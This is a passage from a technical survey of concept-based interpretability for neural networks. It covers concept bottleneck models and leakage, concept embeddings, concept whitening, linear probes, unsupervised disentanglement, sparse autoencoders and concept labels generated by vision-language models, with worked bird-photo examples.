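*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) uses a hard bottleneck, which rounds 0.9 and 0.8 to the same "red wing" value for both birds. Rounding blocks the gradient, the signal used to update the earlier layers, so either f is trained separately on the true labels or training uses a smooth approximation of the rounding step.

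Hard bottlenecks classify poorly when the concept list is too short. PartImageNet labels 40 types of part for 158 classes, and Alshami and colleagues found that even a classifier given the true yes-or-no labels identified only about 12% of the images. Hard bottlenecks reached 9% to 10%, while a standard soft bottleneck reached 71% with about the same concept accuracy. Nearly all of that difference must come from information that the 40 labels do not contain.

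### A vector for each concept

Concept embedding models address the same shortage by giving each concept more room. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, compute two vectors for every concept in every image, one for "present" (c⁺) and one for "absent" (c⁻). A scoring function turns the pair into a probability p, and f receives the mixture

ĉ = p·c⁺ + (1 − p)·c⁻

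Suppose the vectors for "red wing" are c⁺ = (2, 1) and c⁻ = (0, −1), and p = 0.1. Then f receives (0.2, −0.8). If a birder corrects the concept to "present", p becomes 1 and f receives (2, 1). To prepare f for such corrections, training randomly replaces p with the true label, a quarter of the time in the paper's experiments.

The design did well when there were few concepts. On a face-recognition task with six concepts for 256 classes, it was about 5 points more accurate than a network trained without concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also trained the model on 28 of the 112 bird concepts and then predicted the other 84 from its vectors with 94.3% accuracy. They present this as evidence of meaningful representations, but it also means that the 28 vectors carry information about concepts other than their own. Within the vectors for "white wings", birds of the same type were close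 together, so a vector labelled with a wing colour also helps to identify the bird.

### Concepts that depend on one another

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) notes that a standard bottleneck treats the concepts as independent once the image is known. Telling the model that a bird is mainly yellow therefore doesn't change its estimate for "yellow crown". Havasi and colleagues addressed this by predicting the concepts one at a time, each from the image and the previous predictions. In *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024) measured this method's prediction time at about 15 times that of a standard bottleneck.

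Their own model predicts all concepts together and also estimates how they vary together. It works on logits, ln(p / (1 − p)), which are 0 for a probability of one half and have no upper or lower limit. For each image, the network predicts a mean logit for every concept and a covariance for every pair, which together define a normal distribution. When a user fixes one concept, the standard formula for conditional normal distributions updates the others:

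new mean of B = old mean of B + (covariance of A and B / variance of A) × shift in A

Suppose a model predicts "yellow body" with a mean logit of −0.5 (a probability of 38%) and "yellow crown" with a mean logit of −0.2 (45%). Both logits have a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.8. When a user confirms that the body is yellow, the model raises that logit by 2.58, the most a 99% confidence region allows here. Because the two logits covary, the crown's logit also rises by 0.8 × 2.58, to 1.86 (87%), without a second correction.

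Before any corrections, the model identified 69.9% of the birds, compared with 67.7% for a hard bottleneck without dependence between concepts. With a small number of corrections, it improved more than the alternatives, and it made predictions as fast as a standard bottleneck. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) adds the same kind of dependence to a trained bottleneck without retraining it from scratch.

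The bird result probably overstates how well the method works. Because the concept labels are assigned by species, concepts are far more predictable from one another than they would be if each bird's plumage were labeled individually. One correction can therefore nearly identify the species and, with it, the remaining concepts. A user's mistake also affects the predictions for related concepts, and Vandenhirtz and colleagues leave handling uncertain corrections to future work.

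### A penalty on extra information

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that the standard losses do not penalize a concept score for encoding information beyond its label. The concept loss requires only that the label can be recovered from the score, so a score that encoded the entire photo could also satisfy it.

Their minimal bottleneck adds a third term, with its own weight γ, that makes each score predictable from its label alone. For a yes-or-no concept, the target score is 3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent, and the penalty grows with the squared distance from that target. Training also adds random noise to the scores, which obscures small differences. Macaws and blackbirds both have red wings, so the penalty pulls both scores for that concept towards 3 and removes the difference between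 them. The fixed targets also give users a value to insert when they correct a concept. Koh and colleagues had to use the 5th or 95th percentile of the unit's scores in the training data.

The effect was most extreme in a test on 3D Shapes, where the task was to name an object's shape but the only concepts were its colour and size, which reveal almost nothing about shape. A standard bottleneck was 100% accurate. The strongest penalty reduced this to 30%, close to guessing among four shapes. Almudévar and colleagues consider such a drop a sign that predictions depend more on the named concepts, since the earlier accuracy did not come from them. On birds, with fewer than half of the attribute groups as concepts, the strongest penalty lowered species accuracy from 77.6% to 73.5% and concept accuracy from 96.3% to 95.8%.

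Later tests of the minimal bottleneck were less favourable. Alshami and colleagues measured a concept accuracy of only 72% on birds, compared with 95% to 96% for other designs. On PartImageNet, it identified 72% of the images, six times what the true concept labels allow, so its representation still contained a lot of extra information despite the penalty. Different choices of γ may explain the disagreement with earlier results, but using the method doesn't guarantee accurate concepts or the removal of extra information, so the trained model still needs to be checked.

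### Concept whitening

Labels can also organise a layer inside an ordinary classifier without forcing the whole decision through it. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, replace one of the network's normalisation layers with a module that works in two steps:

1. Whitening subtracts the average from the layer's activations and rescales them so that every axis has a variance of 1 and no two axes are correlated.
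2. A rotation turns the axes so that examples of the first concept score as high as possible on the first axis, examples of the second concept on the second axis, and so on. Rotating whitened data leaves it whitened, so this step does not undo the first.

Most training updates improve the classification, and every twentieth batch also adjusts the rotation using the concept examples. Those examples can come from a separate dataset, so the main dataset doesn't need concept labels. Chen and colleagues trained scene classifiers this way, using cropped photos of objects such as beds and airplanes as concept examples. After one extra pass over the training data, the classifiers' accuracy was within a percentage point of the original networks' accuracy.

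The module also separated the concepts. The ratio of the average similarity between images of different concepts to that between images of the same concept fell from 0.94 in a standard network to 0.35. But the layer has many more axes than named concepts, and the classifier can use all of them, so the named axes explain only part of a decision. Uncorrelated axes also represent correlated concepts poorly. If curved beaks and red wings tend to occur together, two such axes cannot both match their labels exactly.

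### Probes and concept activation vectors

The option that needs the fewest resources is to keep the trained network unchanged and fit a linear probe to the activations of one layer, as Kim and colleagues do.

Consider a layer with just two activations, the first of which responds to red feathers and the second to foliage. Two photos with red wings give (4, 6) and (6, 2). Two photos without red wings give (0, 4) and (2, 0). A common type of linear classifier places the boundary as far as possible from the nearest points on both sides, which here gives the line

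2a₁ + a₂ = 9

Both positive photos score 14 on the left-hand side and both negative photos score 4. The probe classifies a new photo with activations (5, 3) as showing a red wing, since 2 × 5 + 3 = 13. The concept activation vector, perpendicular to the line, is (2, 1), or (0.89, 0.45) after scaling to length 1.

The vector gives foliage half the weight of red feathers because the positive photos happened to contain more of it. A photo with dense leaves and no red wing, at (2, 6), scores 10, so the probe wrongly accepts it. If the user adds this one photo to the negative examples and refits the probe without changing the network, the best boundary becomes a₁ = 3 and the vector becomes (1, 0), which gives foliage no weight.

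A probe also depends on how the network arranges its activations. Chen and colleagues point out that ordinary training does not ensure that a straight boundary can separate a concept's examples from others. If all activations lie far from zero in the same direction, vectors from zero to different concepts can look nearly identical. Kazhdan and colleagues extracted concepts from trained networks with only 500 labelled images, but accuracy fell for concepts that mattered less to the network's task. This makes sense because training does little to preserve information the task does not need. Probing is therefore useful for finding out what an existing model represents, but a user who needs the model to represent particular concepts is better off with bottleneck training.

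### What the labels fix in the representation

Without concept labels, a network can swap or mix its internal units, adjust the next layer to match, and produce the same output, so nothing in its training makes unit 7 stand for red wings. The concept loss prevents this swapping and mixing. In a bottleneck with one number per concept, the list of labels determines how many units there are and what each is supposed to mean.

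Human concept annotations do not determine which evidence a unit uses. When Chen and colleagues placed their module near the start of the network, the "airplane" axis responded to white or grey objects on a blue background. A layer that early can't recognise an airplane, so training aligned the axis with the closest feature the layer could detect. The axis was still labelled correctly and would have given the right answer for most airplane photos.

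Training on concept labels also doesn't prevent the concept scores from carrying other information. *GlanceNets* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2022) discusses an experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues in which a model learned two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", from handwritten digits. On the remaining digits, where both concepts are false, the two scores still separated even digits from odd ones clearly better than chance. A 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so the "4" score can differ between them even though neither is a 4.

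Marconato and colleagues argue that more labels for 4 and 5 would not help, because a better detector of those digits' shapes may reveal even more about similar shapes. Their model instead rejects inputs that look unlike its training data. This prevents misuse of the scores on unfamiliar digits, but not leakage that lets a model tell macaws from blackbirds, since both are in the training set.

### Cost, missing concepts and a fixed vocabulary

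Labelling all 312 attributes in 11,788 bird photos took about 3.7 million judgements. Koh and colleagues argue that the extra cost of labelling concepts can be small in medicine, where a doctor already has to examine each image and a new training case may require an invasive procedure. The argument is weaker when annotators have to be hired just to label concepts.

Missing concepts are harder to fix by spending money. In the 2026 paper on leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga trained models on only 22 bird concepts. An independently trained bottleneck identified 47.6% of the birds, while a model with the same 22 concept units and 500 unlabelled ones identified 73.3%, with almost the same concept AUC. Users' corrections had little effect on earlier models with so many free units. They did affect this model because its training included an extra task loss, calculated with every predicted concept replaced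 by its true label.

Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that some leakage is necessary whenever the concept list is incomplete, and that a model without leakage would still explain its decisions only partially. Almudévar and colleagues would count the accuracy gained through leakage as a defect. Whether leakage is acceptable depends on how the model is used. A birder who wants the right species and the option to correct the model is better off with the 500 extra units. An auditor who needs the 22 named concepts to account for the decision cannot accept those units, because much of the model's accuracy comes from them and they have no names.

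The vocabulary is also fixed before training starts. Adding "forked tail" to a finished bottleneck means labelling the training photos again, adding a unit and retraining at least the last step. A probe needs only a new set of examples, but it can find the concept only if the network already represents it.

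## Training without concept annotations

Without concept labels, training can only require a network's internal numbers to be useful for another task, such as reconstructing the image or predicting the species. This does not determine which concepts, if any, the numbers represent.

### Why the data do not determine the concepts

Research on disentanglement usually assumes that a few independent factors produce each image. Suppose two factors produce every bird photo: r, the redness of the wing, and c, the curvature of the beak. Both follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and neither predicts the other. Rotating the two axes by 45 degrees gives two new quantities:

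u = (r + c) / √2

v = (r − c) / √2

The variables u and v also have mean 0 and variance 1. Because they are jointly normal and their covariance is (1 − 1) / 2 = 0, they are independent. They also determine r and c. A programmer could therefore rewrite a program that draws birds from r and c so that it draws the same birds, with the same frequencies, from u and v.

A network trained only on the finished photos cannot identify which program drew them. If it learns u and v, a redder wing changes both numbers, and neither represents the wing or the beak alone.

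Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that the same problem arises for any two or more independent, continuous factors. Infinitely many transformations make every new factor depend on every old one without changing the distribution of the data. The example uses a normal distribution that looks the same from every angle, so a simple rotation is enough. A rotation would change a uniform distribution, but some more complicated transformations would not. More photos don't help, because the two programs would agree even on an infinite number of them.

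The theorem applies when the learner sees only the inputs, the factors are independent, and any process could have turned the factors into images. Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent factors. They stress that a method can still succeed in practice. Its architecture may favour r and c over u and v, and if r and c are the real factors, the method will find them, although the unlabelled data cannot confirm that it has.

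### What can rule out the rotated factors

A learner can reject u and v if it has slightly more information. Suppose it receives pairs of photos and knows that only one factor differs within each pair. When only the redness differs, r changes and c stays the same, but u and v both change. Consecutive video frames provide similar information, since most of a scene stays the same between them.

Data from several environments can also help. Suppose a second set of photos comes from a region where redness varies more, with a variance of 4. There, the covariance of u and v is (4 − 1) / 2 = 1.5, so they are no longer independent, but r and c are independent in both regions.

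A third option is to restrict the model. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) rederives a classic result for features that are weighted sums of independent factors. If at most one factor is normally distributed, the data determine the factors, apart from trivial changes such as their order. For example, let r and c be uniform between −1 and 1. A photo with the highest possible u must have r = c = 1, which forces v to be 0. So u and v depend on each other, and a learner that considers only weighted sums can reject them as the factors.

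Sparsity, the assumption that each image shows only a few concepts, is another such restriction. Suppose the features are a weighted sum of directions, one per concept, and at most s concepts are present at a time. Squires and Ravikumar show that the data determine the directions and their weights, apart from order and scale, if no direction in any set of 2s is a weighted sum of the others. This condition prevents two explanations of the same image, because if two different sets of s concepts produced identical features, their difference would be a combination of at most 2s directions that adds up to zero. The proof also assumes that every combination of s concepts can occur in the data, which is rarely true of real images.

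*When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (2022) proves that a method can recover the components of an image model's features when the components act on the image through disjoint or independent mechanisms. The guarantee covers only components that the features encode linearly.

### Variational autoencoders

An autoencoder consists of an encoder that compresses the input into a few numbers and a decoder that reconstructs the input from them. In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the encoder outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for each unit, and the decoder receives a random value z drawn from that normal distribution. The β-VAE, a common version for disentanglement, minimises

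L = E[−log p(x | z)] + β Σⱼ KL(N(μⱼ, σⱼ²) ‖ N(0, 1))

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far each unit's distribution is from a standard normal one. For a single unit it equals ½(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1).

A unit with μ = 0 and σ² = 1 for every photo has a penalty of 0 and carries no information. A unit with μ = 2 and σ² = 0.1 carries a fairly precise value and has a penalty of 2.70. With β = 1, the model is an ordinary VAE, and using that unit lowers the total loss if it reduces the reconstruction error by more than 2.70. With β = 4, the reduction has to be more than 10.8.

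Researchers hope that such a tight limit will make the network learn the true factors, because storing each factor separately may be the most compact way to describe the image. But a large β also removes small details such as an eye-ring, which covers so few pixels that encoding it barely lowers the reconstruction error. Of the other versions, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE penalise overall dependence between the units, and DIP-VAE pushes their covariances towards zero.

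Independent units also fit correlated concepts poorly, as do the uncorrelated axes of concept whitening. Do and Tran (2019) point out in *Theory and Evaluation Metrics for Learning Disentangled Representations* that real factors are often correlated, such as beards and short hair in photos of people.

A large experiment confirmed that the choice of penalty does not solve the problem. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) summarises results from more than 12,000 models trained with six methods on seven datasets. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the results, and settings and random seeds mattered more. Settings that worked well on another dataset beat a random choice only 59.3% of the time. No training measure reliably identified the good runs, so a user would need some labels to know which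 model to keep. The datasets were mostly simple artificial images, where finding the factors should be easier than in photographs.

### Concepts found through a classifier

A VAE is trained to reconstruct the whole image, including the sky behind a bird. Other methods look for concepts in the information a classifier uses.

Self-explaining networks, which Alvarez Melis and Jaakkola introduced in 2018, learn concepts and the classification task together. An encoder computes concept scores hᵢ(x), and a decoder learns to reconstruct the image from them. A second network computes a weight θᵢ(x) for each concept, and the score for a class is the sum of θᵢ(x) × hᵢ(x). The weights can differ between images, so training penalises weights that change abruptly when the concept scores change slightly. Near any one image, the model behaves approximately like a weighted sum with fixed weights, which a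 person can follow.

Automatic concept-based explanation (ACE), a 2019 method by Ghorbani and colleagues, explains a classifier that has already been trained:

1. Cut the images of one class into segments of several sizes.
2. Resize each segment, pass it through the classifier and record the activations at one layer.
3. Group segments with similar activations, and discard outliers and groups that come from very few images.
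4. Treat each group as the examples for a concept activation vector, and rank the groups by their effect on the class score.

For scarlet macaws, the groups might show red feathers, hooked beaks and leaves. Finding a group of leaves is useful if the classifier relies on the background. But each segment can belong to only one group, even if it shows both feathers and leaves.

CRAFT, which Fel and colleagues introduced in 2023, removes this limit with non-negative matrix factorisation. It collects the activations of many image crops in a matrix A and approximates A by a product U × W, where the rows of W are concept directions and U holds the amount of each concept in each crop. For example, a crop with activations (2, 3, 1) is 2 × (1, 0, 0.5) + 3 × (0, 1, 0). All the numbers must be zero or positive, so concepts cannot cancel one another. CRAFT can also repeat this at an earlier layer to divide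 a broad concept into narrower ones. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the factorisation requires non-negative activations, but many layers of a language model have negative ones.

In 2020, Yeh and colleagues proposed completeness-aware discovery, which searches for a small set of directions that preserves the classifier's accuracy. The method measures how strongly the features align with each direction, and a small network uses only those measurements to rebuild the features for the rest of the classifier. Accuracy alone again doesn't determine the directions, because the small network can undo any rotation of them. The method therefore adds terms to the training objective that draw each direction towards a group of similar image patches and push different directions apart.

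### Sparse autoencoders

Most VAEs for disentanglement use only about ten units. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has thousands, often many more than the layer it analyses, but only a few are active for any one input. It takes the features x that a finished network computes and learns to reconstruct them in two steps:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder produces the unit activations f, with σ setting negative values to zero. Each column of the decoder matrix W_dec is one unit's direction, and together these directions form the dictionary. The original version of the loss adds a sparsity penalty to the reconstruction error:

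L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

A top-k autoencoder instead keeps the k highest activations and sets the others to zero, so it does not need the penalty.

Suppose a macaw photo has the features (3, 4, 0.2), and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0, 0) for red feathers, (0, 1, 0) for a curved beak and (0, 0, 1) for foliage. If the encoder uses the same directions and all biases are zero, the activations are 3, 4 and 0.2. With k = 2, the autoencoder keeps the two largest activations, 3 and 4, and reconstructs the features as (3, 4, 0), with a squared error of 0.04. The explanation is that the photo shows red feathers and a curved beak.

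With the sparsity penalty and λ = 1, the loss is lowest when the activations are 2.5, 3.5 and 0. The penalty removes the weak foliage unit, but it also shrinks the other two activations below their true values. Barez and colleagues list avoiding this shrinkage as one of the advantages of top-k autoencoders.

### Layer, dictionary size and sparsity

The user has to choose which layer to analyse, how many units to learn and how many can be active at once. Barez and colleagues report that the middle layers of language models have the richest structure, while early layers stay close to individual words and late layers are more specific to the output. Their rule of thumb is to use 2 to 4 times as many units as features for early layers, 4 to 8 times for middle layers and 8 to 16 times for late layers.

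In a small dictionary, one unit may have to cover several meanings, such as a "bank" unit that responds to both finance and rivers. A larger dictionary may improve on this by splitting that unit into "investment bank" and "river bank". But extra units can also go unused. In a poorly tuned autoencoder, 10% to 50% of the units may never or almost never activate.

Larger dictionaries can also combine concepts that a person would keep separate. Suppose we add a fourth direction, (0.6, 0.8, 0), to the macaw dictionary, representing red feathers and a curved beak together. With λ = 1, the lowest loss is 6.54 using the separate units and 4.79 using only the combined unit, with an activation of 4.5. The sparsity penalty therefore favours a single "macaw" unit, even though "red feathers" and "curved beak" would also describe birds that the combined unit does not fit.

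A related failure is absorption, in which a general unit stays inactive on inputs where a narrower one is active. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a unit for words that start with S may miss the word "short" because a separate "short" unit has taken over part of its direction, so that one unit is active instead of two. A user who looks only at words that activate the general unit will find that they all start with S and won't notice that it misses "short".

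In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a sparse autoencoder with some number of units finds a complete list of basic concepts. They compared eight autoencoders with 768 to 98,304 units, trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. They also compared two with 16,384 and 32,768 units on the larger Gemma 2 2B.

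Their first test, called stitching, adds a unit from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one. If the reconstruction error falls, the unit carries information that the smaller autoencoder lacked. If the error rises, the smaller autoencoder already represented that information, and the researchers swap the matching units instead. The larger autoencoders contained both kinds of unit, so the smaller ones had missed some information entirely. By adding new units and swapping the rest, the researchers moved in steps from 768 units to 12,288, and each step reduced the error on average.

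In a second test, Leask and colleagues trained another sparse autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary. It split a unit for "Einstein" into parts including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The language model may not build its representation of Einstein from these parts, so the result is stronger evidence that there is no unique list of concepts than that this particular breakdown is correct. They recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing one that suits the task.

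Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, trained top-k autoencoders on GPT-2 with three dictionary sizes and three values of k, the number of active units. They then paraphrased texts and measured how often units active on the original stayed active on the paraphrase. For rare units, this share fell from 64.5% at k = 32 to 49.7% at k = 128, although reconstruction improved. Dictionary size changed this share by only about 2 percentage points.

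Units drop out because, at k = 128, many scores lie close to the cutoff between active and inactive units, so a small change in wording can push a unit out of the top k. Units nearest the cutoff dropped out 94.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those farthest above it. Some losses are appropriate, since a unit for a particular word should switch off when the paraphrase replaces that word, but this does not explain why the losses grew with k. A user who chooses k by reconstruction error alone may therefore end up with less reliable rare concepts.

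### Different seeds, different dictionaries

Two training runs with the same data and settings but different random starting values can learn different units. According to Barez and colleagues, such runs often share fewer than half of their units, and the common and clear-cut units are the most stable.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, checked separately whether different training runs learn the same directions and whether they activate the same units. They trained top-k autoencoders with 4,096 units and matched the units between runs. On the language model Pythia-160M, matched directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.81, but only 40% of the units active in either run for a given input were active in both. On the image model DINOv2, the similarity was 0.84 and the overlap was 52%.

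With the four-direction macaw dictionary, two runs can produce different activations even when their directions are the same. The features (3, 4, 0) equal 3 × "red feathers" plus 4 × "curved beak", but also 5 × the combined unit. One run could activate two concepts and another only one, both with no reconstruction error. Nelson and colleagues prove that runs must nearly agree if the reconstruction error is low, concepts that occur together have clearly different directions, and concepts appear in sufficiently varied combinations.

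They also built versions meant to satisfy these conditions more closely. Allowing negative activations and penalising similar directions raised the overlap to 53% on Pythia and 59% on DINOv2. Adding a more powerful encoder gave the lowest reconstruction error on both models but also the lowest overlap, 38% and 36%. Reconstruction error therefore does not reliably indicate whether another run would find the same concepts.

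Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, attribute part of the instability to the encoder. An ordinary encoder computes all activations in one step, and the dictionary then learns from these activations even though they are often not the best ones for it. Their method, consistent sparse dictionary learning, removes the encoder and searches for the best activations separately for each input. It then re-estimates the nonzero activations without the sparsity penalty, to undo the shrinkage, and updates the dictionary. Another penalty discourages units that are active together from having nearly the same direction.

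On artificial data with a known dictionary, the method recovered the true directions and activations almost perfectly in all 16 settings, while ordinary autoencoders did well only in the easier ones. For a top-k autoencoder, the average similarity to the true directions fell from 0.98 with 3,072 units to 0.18 with about 12,000.

On two vision and two language models, the new method's directions had an average similarity of 0.84 between seeds, and its activations had an average correlation of 0.78. These figures are 17.6% and 35.9% higher than the average of six types of sparse autoencoder. They are only 1.9% and 13.3% higher than the best of the six on each measure, so the main improvement is in the activations. The method takes longer to train, and Choi and colleagues tested it only on small models with 768 features per layer.

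Agreement between seeds doesn't show which level of detail is right. When a dictionary for features from the image model CLIP was made four times larger and allowed four times as many active units, one "golden retriever" unit corresponded to six units for details such as fur, tails and muzzle shapes. Two runs can also learn the same misleading combination, such as the "macaw" unit. In the artificial data, dictionaries that agreed more between seeds also tended to be closer to the true dictionary, but real networks have no known dictionary to compare with.

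### Giving a unit a name

The usual first step in naming a unit is to look at the inputs that activate it most. Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini (2025), in *SPARC*, did this with the top ten images for unit 6463 of an autoencoder they trained jointly on two image models and a text model. In one version, the unit responded to different kinds of image in the two image models and never to text. When they forced all three models to activate the same units, it responded to the same kind of object in each. A name that fits a unit in one model may therefore be wrong for the unit with the same number in another.

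Looking through thousands of units by hand takes too long, so researchers often use a language model. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, describe the standard procedure:

1. Show the language model the inputs that activate the unit, and ask for a short description.
2. Give a language model the description and new inputs, and ask it to predict how active the unit will be on each.
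3. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

Suppose the top ten photos for a unit all show scarlet macaws with their wings spread. Both "red wing" and "macaw" fit, but four new photos can separate them:

| New photo | Actual activation | Predicted from "red wing" | Predicted from "macaw" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarlet macaw, wings spread | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Red-winged blackbird | 0 | 1 | 0 |
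| Scarlet macaw, wings hidden | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Sparrow | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correlation is 0.11 for "red wing" and 0.99 for "macaw". The blackbird and the macaw with hidden wings account for the difference. Both names would have passed a test that used only more of the unit's strongest examples. The new inputs should include some that fit the description but do not activate the unit. Such inputs can also reveal that a "starts with S" unit does not activate on "short".

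Sun and colleagues use the test during training. Without concept labels, their text classifier learns 20 concepts, each of which highlights certain words in a document. A language model describes each concept from ten examples, and another language model uses the description to highlight words in up to 100 further examples. Training then reduces the difference between the two sets of highlights. If the first language model can't identify a meaning for a concept, training suppresses the concept's activations. This makes the concepts easier to describe, but the language model supplies a form of supervision. The explanation may also lose patterns that matter to the classifier but have no simple description.

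## Letting a vision-language model supply the labels or the names

A vision-language model (VLM), trained on images paired with text, can do part of the annotation by scoring each photo against a phrase such as "red wing". Some methods start with a fixed list of phrases, which gives the user control over the vocabulary, and use a VLM to score or label every image. Others discover units in a network, for example with a sparse autoencoder, and name them afterwards. Starting from discovered units ensures that the network already represents each pattern.

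### Choosing the phrases first

The user can write the phrases, but most methods ask a language model which properties help to recognise each class. Filters then remove unsuitable answers but miss some. *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) lists examples from published vocabularies for CUB, including "a Mohs hardness of 10", "loud, rasping voice" and "a trackpad or mouse".

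Two methods from 2023 score the phrases with CLIP, which turns images and phrases into vectors in the same space. The concept score is the cosine similarity between the image's vector and the phrase's vector. LaBo ("language in a bottle"), by Yang and colleagues, passes these similarities straight to a linear classifier, so it has to run CLIP on every new image. The label-free CBM, by Oikarinen and colleagues, trains a concept layer on another backbone to reproduce the similarities, so it can work without CLIP after training.

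VLG-CBM (Srivastava et al., 2024) labels concepts with an object detector instead of using similarity. The detector, Grounding DINO, takes text phrases, searches an image for each one, and returns a box and a confidence score for each match. VLG-CBM discards the low-confidence boxes and marks the concepts in the remaining boxes as present. It can also train on cut-outs of the boxes, which makes the concepts less dependent on the background.

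### One photo, three phrases

Suppose a photo shows a scarlet macaw, which has red wings and a curved beak but no forked tail. The table gives made-up similarities between this photo and each phrase, along with the average and standard deviation of each phrase's similarity over the whole dataset.

| Phrase | In the photo? | Similarity | Dataset average | Standard deviation | Standardised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
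| Red wing | Yes | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.03 | +2.0 |
| Curved beak | Yes | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.02 | +2.0 |
| Forked tail | No | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.02 | −0.5 |

A threshold of 0.27 accepts the red wing but misses the beak. Lowering it to 0.23 accepts the beak but also the forked tail. No threshold labels all three correctly, because the forked tail, which is absent, scores higher than the visible beak. Some phrases score higher than others on bird photos in general. Subtracting each phrase's average score and dividing by its standard deviation corrects for this, and a threshold of 1 then labels all three correctly.

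Standardising the scores doesn't help if CLIP ranks the photos wrongly for a phrase. If CLIP associates "curved beak" with parrots in general, a macaw facing away from the camera will still score high. LaBo and the label-free CBM avoid thresholds by using the scores directly, which makes leakage possible.

### How well the labels match human ones

Debole and colleagues compared VLM labels with human labels on three datasets. On 3D Shapes, the task was to decide whether the image showed a red pill, using 42 yes-or-no concepts. On CelebA, the task was to predict a person's recorded gender from 39 other attributes, and on CUB, it was to identify 200 species from 112 concepts. All methods used the human annotators' vocabulary, so badly chosen concepts could not explain the differences.

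In the next table, precision is the share of the VLM's "present" labels that agree with the human labels, and recall is the share of the human "present" labels that the VLM found. LLaVA-Phi3 is a small VLM that answers questions about images.

| Labelling model | 3D Shapes: precision / recall | CelebA: precision / recall | CUB: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 32% / 30% | 58% / 65% | 53% / 58% |
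| Grounding DINO | 18% / 64% | 56% / 54% | 97% / 90% |
| LLaVA-Phi3 | 13% / 13% | 69% / 67% | 92% / 66% |

Each 3D Shapes image shows exactly five of the 42 concepts, so random labels would have a precision of about 12%. LLaVA's precision was barely higher. Debole and colleagues suspect the artificial images were too unlike the models' training data, since the models had almost certainly learned ordinary colours and shapes. CLIP's figures also depend on the separate classifier that the researchers fitted for each concept to turn CLIP's features into yes-or-no labels.

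About a fifth of CUB's concept labels are positive, so Grounding DINO's figures would mean that roughly 97% of its labels matched CUB's species-level labels. As Saralajew and colleagues note, CUB's labels come from a majority vote and apply to every photo of a species, so a labeller that marked only what is visible in each photo should agree with them less closely.

A likely reason is that the prompt for LLaVA named the class of each image before asking about a concept, so LLaVA could answer using learned information about the species. The original VLG-CBM takes a similar shortcut by searching for each phrase only in images of the classes it was assigned to. If Debole and colleagues kept this step, it would also have raised Grounding DINO's agreement.

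### Accurate tasks, inaccurate concepts

Debole and colleagues then trained five models: a standard CBM with human labels, another with LLaVA's labels, LaBo, a label-free CBM and VLG-CBM. They measured task performance with F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for perfect predictions. Each cell gives task F1, then the reported concept AUC.

| Model | 3D Shapes | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
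| CBM, human labels | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.95 / 0.75 | 0.69 / 0.91 |
| CBM, LLaVA labels | 0.54 / 0.17 | 0.95 / 0.51 | 0.66 / 0.43 |
| LaBo | 0.76 / 0.31 | 0.97 / 0.38 | 0.27 / 0.25 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.96 / 0.31 | 0.99 / 0.41 | 0.68 / 0.25 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.52 / 0.24 | 0.98 / 0.32 | 0.60 / 0.79 |

On 3D Shapes, the label-free CBM did the task almost as well as the human-labelled model, but its concept AUC was 0.31, compared with 0.99 for the human-labelled model. On CelebA, every VLM-based model matched or beat the human-labelled one on the task, but their concepts were worse. VLG-CBM did much better on CUB, with a concept AUC of 0.79, which is consistent with how closely Grounding DINO agreed with the labels on that dataset.

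The human-labelled model also scored best at keeping concepts separate on all three datasets. VLG-CBM had the least leakage on 3D Shapes but nearly the maximum on CelebA, and the human-labelled model had the most on CUB.

Many of the AUC values are below 0.5, which would be worse than guessing, so they are probably not ordinary AUCs. *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) reports a concept AUC of 0.72 for the label-free CBM on 3D Shapes. The task F1 of 0.96 and the disentanglement score are the same as before, so the AUC calculation probably changed rather than the model. The earlier values are consistent with the area under a precision-recall curve, for which guessing scores only about 0.12 on 3D Shapes. The corrected gap between 0.72 and 0.99 is smaller than the original one but still large.

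The 2025 study has other limits. It used small VLMs that are now old, because such methods normally use them and larger ones cost more. LaBo was the only model without a backbone pretrained on CUB, which probably explains much of its poor result there. The fixed vocabulary of 112 concepts also put the VLM-based methods at a disadvantage on the task, since their published results on CUB used 370 to more than 2,000.

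### Adding a few hundred human labels

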